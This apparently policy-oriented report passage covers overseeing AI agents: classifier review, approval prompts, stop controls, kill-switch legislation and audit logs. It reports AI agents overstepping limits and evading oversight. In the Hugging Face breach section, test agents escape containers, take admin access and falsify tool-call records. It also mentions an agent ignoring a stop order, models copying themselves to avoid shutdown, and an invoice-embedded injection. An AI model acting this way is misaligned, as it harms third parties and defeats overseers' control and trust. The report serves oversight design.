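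In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit the user's project without review. Another AI model, called a classifier, reviews most other actions. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for its own action. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

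The classifier can miss a dangerous action or block a harmless one. Anthropic measured the first error on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and the second on 10,000 ordinary actions. A quick first check missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Adding a slower second check cut the needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic adopted the two-stage version, presumably because few programmers would tolerate one interruption in every twelve actions.

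In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. A user who writes "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The user knows what she meant, so she can judge this better than the classifier, provided she is paying attention.

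Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users had chosen their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. A test that Anthropic commissioned found no successful prompt injections against three Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% of attacks succeeded even with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves.

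If the law had required both a classifier and a person to check commands, the person would have added little in the experiment. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that auto mode would have allowed. Together, the testers and auto mode would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The person would add more if the prompts were rare enough to read, but the experiment did not test this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

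A rule that a human must approve every consequential action would prohibit Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's evidence suggests that programmers would then let through more of the dangerous commands than auto mode does, although better approval prompts than Claude Code's might reduce the difference.

### Rules that mostly say "ask"

Standing rules should avoid both problems, because the clerk decides once, while she is paying attention, and ordinary software then applies her decision. Yan tested whether such rules protect people better than the alternatives.

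The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assistant's assigned tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

One group approved or refused all 18 actions. A second group decided on only ten, including all seven that overreached, because a model had already allowed the other eight, which were harmless. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

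| | Approve each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

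This is because people rarely used the rules to decide anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreaching actions the agent carried out in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

The crude categories may explain part of this. Somebody who wants the assistant to book a taxi but not buy a lounge pass cannot choose "never" for spending. But the categories do not explain the choices about private information. Every action of that kind in the scripted day overreached, so "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would try to do, so "ask" may have seemed prudent.

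It is harder to explain why these participants approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided every action. Stricter people had chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts, which would raise the approval rate among the rest, but this can't be the whole explanation because the group blocked less even counting automatic refusals. Perhaps people felt they had already taken precautions by writing rules. It is unclear from Yan's data whether this is right, and participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

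The study has other weaknesses. It covered one simulated day with no real money at stake. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. Unlike Anthropic's, the study's automated review could only allow an action or refer it to a person, so participants made every decision to block.

Yan suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send to them for approval, and using their repeated decisions to propose narrower rules for them to confirm. If the clerk has approved ten payments to the packaging supplier, the interface could offer to allow payments to that supplier up to £5,000. But she may have approved them without reading them. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may only reflect fatigue.

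Experienced users' rules are decisive but often very broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is close to letting it do anything. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad.

Overriding the user sometimes seems sensible, but a badly drafted law could prohibit it. Feng and colleagues want a user's rules to override any setting that lets the agent approve its own actions, but they also want developers to detect and remove rules that disable safeguards. A law can accommodate both by treating a user's prohibitions differently from her permissions. If a finance manager prohibits payments to new accounts, neither the agent nor an automated reviewer should be able to lift the prohibition, but the software firm should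 be free to hold a suspicious payment even if she has allowed all payments.

Users must also be able to change or revoke a permission after granting it. Only six of the 21 systems in Michael and Roesner's review clearly let them do so. Commercial products generally do better, but the researchers could not withdraw folder access from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, during a session. When they reopened an old session, the agent still had access.

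### Watch mode

An approval prompt takes a moment of the user's attention, but watch mode requires her to stay present for as long as the agent works on a sensitive site. Feng and colleagues cite OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent as examples, which take regular screenshots as they work but stop taking them in watch mode.

To offer supervised operation, a firm needs software that recognises a sensitive page, pauses the agent until the user is present, and reduces what the scaffold stores. Recognising the page is the difficult part. If the software misses a bank page, the agent works there unsupervised and may keep a screenshot of the account balance. If it flags too many pages, it repeatedly calls the user back unnecessarily.

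In a hypothetical example, an agent opens 1,000 pages in a day, 20 of which are sensitive. A cautious detector catches 19 of the 20 but also triggers on 8% of the harmless pages, so the user has to watch 97 times, about 78 of them needlessly. A more relaxed detector catches 16 of the sensitive pages and triggers on 0.5% of the harmless ones. The user has to watch only 21 times, but the agent visits four sensitive pages unsupervised.

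A regulator could avoid some of this by listing places where watch mode must always apply, such as the websites of licensed banks, because ordinary software can check an address against a list. Firms would still need a detector for cases the list doesn't cover, such as a bank statement attached to an email.

Watch mode suits a one-off task, such as having an agent book and pay for a holiday. It makes little sense for the accounts agent, which might spend all day on the bank's website while the clerk sits beside it. Her presence also doesn't guarantee that she is attentive. Feng and colleagues compare watch mode to the rule that drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving keep their hands on the wheel, which a driver can obey while thinking about something else.

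### What a rule should require

A law that required only approval prompts would let firms use the short description that led Hossain's volunteers to approve 55% of unsafe requests. A law that required customisable rules might achieve even less, since firms could comply by offering a menu of "allow", "ask" and "never", and most of Yan's participants chose "ask". Under either law, a firm could point to a human decision when something went wrong.

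Duties that limit what the agent may do are more promising. The law could prohibit an agent from taking certain actions unless a person or a standing rule has authorised that exact action, and void the authorisation if the details change. A tester can check this without judging how closely anyone was paying attention, by approving a payment to one account, changing the account number and seeing whether the money goes out. The tester would also have to try the agent's other ways of reaching the bank, including its browser.

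The best-supported requirement for approval prompts is that they show the exact details of the proposed action, the user's original instruction and the relevant history. The evidence for linking these facts together is weaker, so a regulator might let the firm choose the layout and require it to test whether people refuse bad requests. The test should hide one dangerous request among many ordinary ones, following Anthropic's method, because reviewers who expect every second request to be malicious are likely to seem more careful than they are.

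Better prompts also take longer to answer. Volunteers needed 33 seconds per prompt with linked evidence. At that rate, the clerk would need about three hours and forty minutes for four hundred payments and eleven minutes for twenty. Lawmakers who want her to read the prompts therefore have to decide which payments can go ahead without one. Payments to new accounts are good candidates for the twenty that still need a prompt. For the rest, the finance manager's limits, enforced by ordinary software, would probably protect the company better than asking the clerk to approve each payment.

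## Stopping, pausing and taking over an agent

If the clerk notices something wrong in the middle of a payment run, there may be no prompt left to refuse, and she has to stop the agent. Typing "stop" into its chat window isn't reliable. In a case Yan describes, an agent that was deleting a safety researcher's emails carried on when the researcher told it to stop. The model may misjudge a typed order, and may not receive it until the scaffold has carried out the tool calls already written. A dependable stop control therefore acts on the scaffold, and it has to do much more than stop the model from generating text.

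### After the clerk presses the button

At 10:14 the clerk sees that the agent has just sent £4,200 to an account she doesn't recognise, and she presses stop. The agent has paid 212 of the day's 400 invoices. One more request has gone to the bank without a reply, and three are waiting in the scaffold. The agent has also started a sub-agent, a second agent working on its behalf, to look up other suppliers' details. Five things now have to happen:

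1. The scaffold stops calling the model, so the model can't propose anything new.
2. The scaffold deletes the three waiting requests and asks the bank what became of the one without a reply.
3. The stop command reaches the sub-agent, and any agents that the sub-agent has started.
4. The company revokes the agent's credentials, so that anything the stop command missed cannot pay anyone.
5. Somebody reverses the finished actions that shouldn't stand, or compensates for them.

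A button that did only the first of these would let three more payments go out.

Reaching the sub-agent requires a record of which agent started which, and the instance identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed could carry that record. If the sub-agent runs on another company's servers, the scaffold can only send that company a request to stop it. Revoking credentials helps because it doesn't require finding the sub-agent first. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises firms to give each agent workload its own identity with revocable access. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, also recommends credentials that expire automatically.

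Token expiry matters because revocation can be slow to take effect. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. If a runaway sub-agent sends a payment every five seconds, a token with an hour left allows 720 more payments, and one with five minutes left allows 60.

The agent's identity should also be separate from the clerk's. If the agent logs in with her password, revoking its access locks her out of the bank's website just when she needs to check the account. The scaffold should also keep permission to read the bank's records, or it can't look up what happened to the missing request.

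### If the scaffold ignores the command

A broken or hijacked scaffold may not carry out a stop command, so the company needs a way to cut the agent off from outside. On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). Its guidance also recommends blocking network connections by default and allowing only the necessary ones, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Where possible, organisations should run the agent separately from its supporting infrastructure and from the computers that run the model (the inference service).

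These are everyday precautions, but they also determine what staff can disconnect in an emergency. If all of the accounts agent's traffic passes through one gateway, an engineer can close that gateway in seconds. If the model runs elsewhere, she can also cut the agent's link to it, and she would probably want to do both. With only the gateway closed, the agent can't reach the bank but could still damage files on its own machine. Cutting off the model stops the agent from making new decisions, but a payment script that it wrote an hour ago might keep running.

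According to DIGIT, the NCSC prefers that particularly risky work be done in an isolated, disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded in advance. An agent that analyses old invoices could work this way, but one that pays invoices needs a connection to the bank.

Someone must also have the authority to disconnect the agent. In earlier guidance, covered by Infosecurity Magazine in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. If only the IT department can close the gateway and nobody there answers the phone at 10:14, the clerk has no backup.

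### Abort, finish or roll back

For each invoice, the agent sends the payment, marks the invoice as paid in the accounting software and emails the supplier. The clerk pressed stop after the £4,200 had gone but before the agent updated the books. The software firm could have designed the stop control in three ways:

| Design | What happens to the £4,200 invoice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Abort immediately | The money has gone, but the invoice still appears unpaid. | A colleague, or tomorrow's run, pays it again. |
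| Finish the current invoice | The agent marks it as paid, sends the email and stops. | If she had pressed stop a few seconds earlier, finishing would have meant sending the money. |
| Roll back | The software reverses any entries and asks the bank to recover the money. | The bank may fail, and restoring an old copy of the database would erase colleagues' work. |

None of these designs guarantees that the money comes back. Software can undo an accounting entry with an opposite entry, but a company can only try to recover the money from a completed payment. An honest supplier might refund it or deduct it from the next invoice. A fraudster will do neither, so in that case it helps to contact the bank quickly.

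In the best design, the scaffold aborts if the payment has not yet left. Once the payment has left, the scaffold should update the books using ordinary software rather than the model, which may still be following the fraudster's hidden instruction. It should skip the email to the supplier, because the books can be correct without it.

To do this, the scaffold must be able to identify which tools have effects it can undo and which records have to change together. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to halt in a safe state, and this would be a reasonable interpretation of "safe" for a payment agent. A tester would therefore have to press stop at each point in the sequence and check the accounting records as well as the bank statement.

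Pausing is less disruptive than stopping because the scaffold keeps the queue and the agent's working memory, so the run can continue. But other work at the company goes on during the pause. In two hours, a colleague might pay one of the waiting invoices by hand, and earlier approvals can go out of date, so the scaffold should recheck the invoices and approvals before it resumes the run. It should also suspend the agent's credentials while the agent is paused.

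### Taking over

The clerk may decide to take over and finish the run herself. An action trace is a poor basis for this, because a history of 213 invoices doesn't quickly tell her where things stand. She needs something like this:

- 211 invoices paid to known accounts, confirmed by the bank
- 1 paid to an unrecognised account (£4,200)
- 1 payment sent, with no reply from the bank
- 187 not paid, including 3 whose requests the scaffold cancelled

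The payment without a reply is the most dangerous for her, because if she sends it again and the original request then goes through, the supplier gets the money twice. As with the action trace, the scaffold should compile this list from the bank's records and its own.

Unfinished work on a website is harder to display. When the clerk takes over the agent's browser, she might find a payment form with the amount and account number already filled in. The form looks like any other, but the account number may have come from the fraudster's invoice. The interface could mark the fields that the agent completed, or clear them.

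The scaffold also has to block the agent from clicking while the clerk types. When she hands control back, the agent must read the current records before continuing, since the invoices she has paid may still be listed as open in its memory.

The clerk works more slowly than the agent she takes over from. If the agent pays 400 invoices in an hour, she can't pay the remaining 187 before the bank's afternoon deadline. A sensible takeover screen would sort them by due date so that she can pay the urgent ones and leave the rest.

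### Repairing the damage

People disagree about what makes a good recovery plan. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written plans. Their 230 participants rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed, side effects and respect for the user's choices, then picked the better one. Participants generally favoured quick, narrowly targeted plans over thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

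Li and colleagues then built BackBench, a set of 50 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop where an agent has done harm and must repair it. In one task, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public channel instead of a private one. It has to delete the message, check who still has access and tell the right people.

The researchers compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The plain agent attempted the repair directly. The other two wrote ten plans and had a second model choose among them. In one version the second model followed a written description of the eight qualities, and in the other it was trained on the participants' judgements. Human judges compared the repairs. The researchers estimated that people would prefer the version with the trained second model to the plain agent 67% of the time, and the version with the written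 description 61%.

These figures show which repairs people preferred, not how many repairs worked. The study also assumed that something had already detected the harm. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some harm is irreversible, and deleting the message doesn't help if colleagues have already read the spreadsheet. Li and colleagues also warn that companies might invest less in prevention if they can point to a recovery system.

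Because people agree so little, the interface should probably offer the clerk a choice of plans. She could resume the run and ask the bank to recover the £4,200, or freeze everything until someone has checked the other 211 payments. Participants preferred quick, targeted repairs, which would favour the first plan, but if one fraudulent invoice got through, others may have too. Whichever she chooses, a fresh agent should carry it out, because the old one still has the fraudster's instruction in its working memory.

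### Shutting down a whole model

The clerk's button stops one company's agent, but the laboratory that runs the underlying model can stop every agent that depends on it. American lawmakers are debating whether governments should be able to order laboratories to do so.

Such an order can affect more people than it targets. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, as Roll Call reports in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Like cancelling trades, a selective shutdown depends on attribution, in this case knowing who is using the model.

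In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- it operates an AI system developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at market cloud prices
- it offers the system to others, for example through a hosted service
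- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year

The bill exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would update the definitions every year.

A covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model running, cut off users' access and shut the system down. It would also have to be able to suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use. This last requirement is the most demanding, for the reason Anthropic discovered in June.

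The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
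- loss of control, which includes the system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)

The definition of loss of control covers any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and it sets no minimum amount of damage. The accounts agent obeying the hidden text in the fraudster's invoice would arguably qualify if the agent runs on a covered model. Read literally, the bill could require laboratories to report a great many small frauds.

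If the department determined that an incident had occurred, it could consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then order the company to take proportionate action. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would verify compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. Violations could cost up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for breaches of the emergency provisions. The bill exempts trivial violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery.

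None of the four kinds of incident counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This exclusion is reasonable, because laboratories deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and would otherwise have to report their own experiments. But the breach of Hugging Face, which the sponsors cite as a reason for the bill, began in an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover such an incident. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion arguably ended when the agents got out. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the exclusion still applied. A clearer exclusion would end as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

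The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### Other proposals

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act that would leave the decision to shut down a model with its developer. On 16 September 2026 he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul feared that an open-ended mandate would apply to ordinary products such as software that analyses drug prescriptions. H.R. 9917's thresholds partly address this concern, although a prescription tool built on a covered model would still stop working if that model were shut down.

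The Stop Rogue AI Act addresses the clerk's problem more directly. It would direct the US standards institute NIST to develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built and operates them, and letting people grant and revoke the agents' access, as Giella (2026) explains in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

California hasn't passed a law either, but it has gone further than Congress in one respect. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 asked officials and experts for recommendations on a kill switch by 16 November, though it did not require one. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* notes that he vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required certain developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown.

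The resulting report recommends that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* says officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. California could therefore act on a threat, whereas H.R. 9917 requires an incident to have occurred. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have to show they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The recommendations aren't binding, but legislators could introduce bills based on them from 7 December.

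### Objections to a kill switch

A shutdown could disrupt services that depend on the model. For the accounts department, this would be an immediate abort that nobody in the company had chosen, and every other customer would face the same thing at once. The sponsors reply that the response would be graduated, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) lists throttling among the abilities that developers must maintain. But the bill only requires the government department writing the rules to consider throttling a model or moving its customers to a backup or an earlier version. A stronger bill would make the backup mandatory for critical services. In any case, firms that build agents should design the scaffold to leave the books in order if the model becomes unavailable.

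People also disagree about who should hold the power. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer can use the kill switch when AI is part of business software. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, considers the federal power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Lieu argues that the government needs clear authority and process. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out any order itself, and officials would get no direct access to its servers. The company could petition the department within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court. The order would remain in force during the petition, which would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. These safeguards offer little protection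 to a company whose main product may be offline while it waits.

The bill is least useful against copies of a model outside the provider's control. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today", because people use so many different models and agents. If a company has published a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies that others have downloaded. The bill directs the department to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions, but doesn't give anyone a way to switch off those copies.

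Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supports the bill partly because models in controlled tests have tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid shutdown. This is a good argument for stopping a model early, but the provider's switch couldn't stop a copy that had already escaped. According to Giella, Bill Gates says that AI systems don't yet take over computers and resist shutdown, and he would prefer mandatory monitoring. Monitoring would be necessary anyway, because someone has to notice a problem before using the switch.

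Thierer also expects that a legal requirement would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only the minimum. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, replies that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. That is plausible for the clerk's stop button, because it gives the customer control. Customers have less reason to pay for a switch that lets someone else turn off their agent, so the market is less likely to supply a good one.

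Thierer's worry is more serious for a capability that companies may never use. H.R. 9917 lets the department investigate, but doesn't require it to verify a shutdown unless there has been an emergency order. California's proposed demonstrations would test the capability before any such order, and an inspector could ask the company to shut down a working copy of its service with test customers connected.

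## Action logs and editable memory

After the clerk stops the agent, somebody has to find out how £4,200 reached a stranger's account. The clerk may remember some of it, but the auditor who arrives months later has only the logs, so they must let someone who has never used the software work out what happened and in what order.

The agent may also have kept notes from the run, and these can affect whom it pays next month. A rule that lets people inspect and edit the notes could conflict with a rule that requires logs to be kept, because investigators need lasting records and people sometimes want information about themselves erased.

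### What a stranger needs to know

A useful log identifies the agent, its authority, each tool call with its details and result, every approval, any sub-agents, and the time of each event. The log of the fraudulent payment might begin with this heading:

*Run 0412. Agent: invoices-7f3c, software version 8.2. Authority D-31: finance manager, approved suppliers only, up to £5,000, until 31 December.*

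| Step | Time (UTC) | Who | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | invoices-7f3c | Open invoice_0881.pdf | Opened |
| 2 | 09:14:03 | invoices-7f3c | Start sub-agent reader-02b1 to extract payment details | Started |
| 2.1 | 09:14:04 | reader-02b1 | Read invoice_0881.pdf | £4,200, account ending 7731 |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | invoices-7f3c | Search purchase orders: packaging supplier, £4,200 | One match |
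| 4 | 09:14:06 | Scaffold | Check supplier name and amount against D-31 | Passed |
| 5 | 09:14:07 | Scaffold | Ask clerk-14 to approve £4,200 to account ending 7731 | Prompt shown |
| 6 | 09:14:10 | clerk-14 | Allow this payment only | Approval A-2207 |
| 7 | 09:14:11 | invoices-7f3c | Send £4,200 to account ending 7731 under A-2207 | Bank: accepted |

The auditor can tell from these eight lines that the account number came from the invoice, because it first appears in step 2.1, and that nobody compared it with the supplier's record. In step 4 the scaffold checked the supplier's name and the amount but not the account, which is a fault the software firm can fix. The clerk approved the payment three seconds after the prompt appeared.

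A less detailed log would omit most of this. If step 4 contained only "permission check passed", the auditor couldn't tell what the scaffold had checked. Without the number 2.1, she might not realise that the reader was working for the invoice agent. Even this log doesn't show whether the clerk read the prompt, or why the model trusted the invoice.

As with action traces, the model shouldn't write the log. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes a framework for safe agents that includes activity journals, which the agent's operating environment generates automatically.

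### Whose name is on the payment

If the agent logs in to the bank with the clerk's password, the bank's log records the agent's £4,200 payment at 09:14:11 as hers. An auditor with only the bank's records would blame her. A dishonest clerk could also pay her cousin by hand and blame the agent.

The company can try to match the bank's log with the scaffold's. This is easy if the amounts differ and both clocks are right, but harder if the clocks are 20 seconds apart and the agent pays the same supplier several identical amounts within a minute. A payment that appears only in the bank's log is a worse problem, because the clerk may have made it by hand or the agent may have found a route to the bank that the scaffold doesn't record.

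Giving all the company's copies of the agent one shared account only partly solves the problem, because the bank still can't tell the copies apart. Sub-agents that use their parent's credentials cause the same confusion on a smaller scale. The bank needs to record both which agent acted and which person authorised it, and the delegation tokens described earlier could carry both.

### The AI Act's logging duties

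Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association VDE, the logs should reveal situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation.

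For remote biometric identification, the Act requires logs to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, it lets the provider choose which events to log.

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. But each company has to keep only the logs it controls. If the recruitment agent uses another company's agent to check references, the provider and the employer might have no control over that company's logs and would then need a contract to get them.

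Like the oversight duties, these start in December 2027 at the earliest and probably don't cover the accounts agent. Its logs depend on accounting law, contracts and the company's own interests.

Six months can be too short a time to keep logs. An applicant may learn a year later that the recruitment agent marked down everyone with a career break, and by then the employer may have lawfully deleted the log. The draft European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, would require providers to consider whether harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible and, if it is, to keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

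The draft's definition of an event also includes "an expected change of circumstances or of states which does not occur". This would suit the accounts agent, because the most important event in its run was a lookup of the supplier's bank details that never happened. But to record a missing step, the scaffold needs a list of expected steps.

The draft would help the auditor less in other respects. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent that pays a fraudster's invoice may pass both tests, since its purpose is to pay invoices. The draft also counts property damage as harm only if it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so a company's loss of £4,200 would not normally qualify.

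### What the standards leave open

The European draft relies on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for much of the technical detail. That text, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), groups the triggers for logging into operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Its headings include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, user requests and model drift, but tool calls and handoffs to other agents have no heading of their own. A provider could record both under a broader heading, but might not. The introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

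Smith, one of Nannini's co-authors, reports in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that in spring 2026 the international standard reached its final draft and the European one went out for public comment. He says the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. Neither was final in June. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists a final draft of the international standard's European edition, and the planned publication date for prEN 18229-1 is May 2027. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to support the Act, a quality management standard.

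A duty to make runs reconstructable should lead firms to build three things, although neither draft guarantees them all.

Without a common event format, an auditor has to translate logs before she can investigate. For example, an invoice agent might record times in UTC, the bank might record them in local time, and the sub-agent's company might record only "OK". VDE notes that the international draft imposes no fixed schema and that its information model is only an example. A provider could therefore comply while using a format that nobody else can read without help.

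Another is an identifier that stays with a request when it is handed off. The run and step numbers must go with the request to the sub-agent and then to the bank, and each recipient must store them. If one company discards them, the companies after it can't trace the request back to the original run and step.

The firm also needs protected storage, which the agent can add to through the scaffold but cannot edit. The firm can make later changes detectable by chaining the entries:

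hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is an entry, and H is a function that turns any text into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so altering step 4 changes the fingerprints of steps 5, 6 and 7. If the firm sends its latest fingerprint to the auditor every night, it can't rewrite last week's log without her noticing. But she can't tell from the chain whether an entry was false when the scaffold wrote it, or whether the scaffold left an entry out.

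### Reconstructing the Hugging Face breach

The Hugging Face breach shows how much investigators can recover from good records, and what prevents them from recovering more. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and two research firms published their findings on 26 August, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

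The figures above come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and Greenblatt of Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They worked mainly from a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning.

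The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so established the order of the main events and who had assigned work to whom. They attributed about 95% of the participating agents to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. They concluded from the agents' reasoning that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked, and that many knew the attack was outside their task. A list of actions alone would have been much weaker evidence of motive.

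The timing of each action was harder to establish. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times.

Names caused confusion too. The agents chose their own names, and an influential agent took one resembling that of the agent that had started the message board. The investigators at first thought that part of this name, "PHASEONE", referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent. A log that assigned each agent a fixed identifier would have avoided this.

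Resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped parts of many transcripts. To estimate how much was missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Other records were false. Some agents broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts. These were obvious small tests, and setting up the deception left visible traces, but METR could not rule out subtler cases.

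The scaffold's records are more reliable than the model's own account only as long as the agent cannot alter the scaffold. An investigator can check them against a second record that the agent can't reach, such as the bank's. But that second record may mislead on its own. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as harmless. A log of that change would normally point to the owner of the credentials, but METR also had the agent's transcript.

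OpenAI made its copy of the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents materially altered the messages, but a copy made outside their reach as the messages arrived would have shown whether they did. METR also doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July. If an operator or an automatic limit stopped them, a log of stop commands could have shown that.

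The investigators' conclusions also depended on what they could see. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added 1,196 more from agents that had interacted with the main message board, and METR then substantially revised its report. METR could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the published version. According to The Decoder, METR says thorough investigations require complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data.

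### Too much to read

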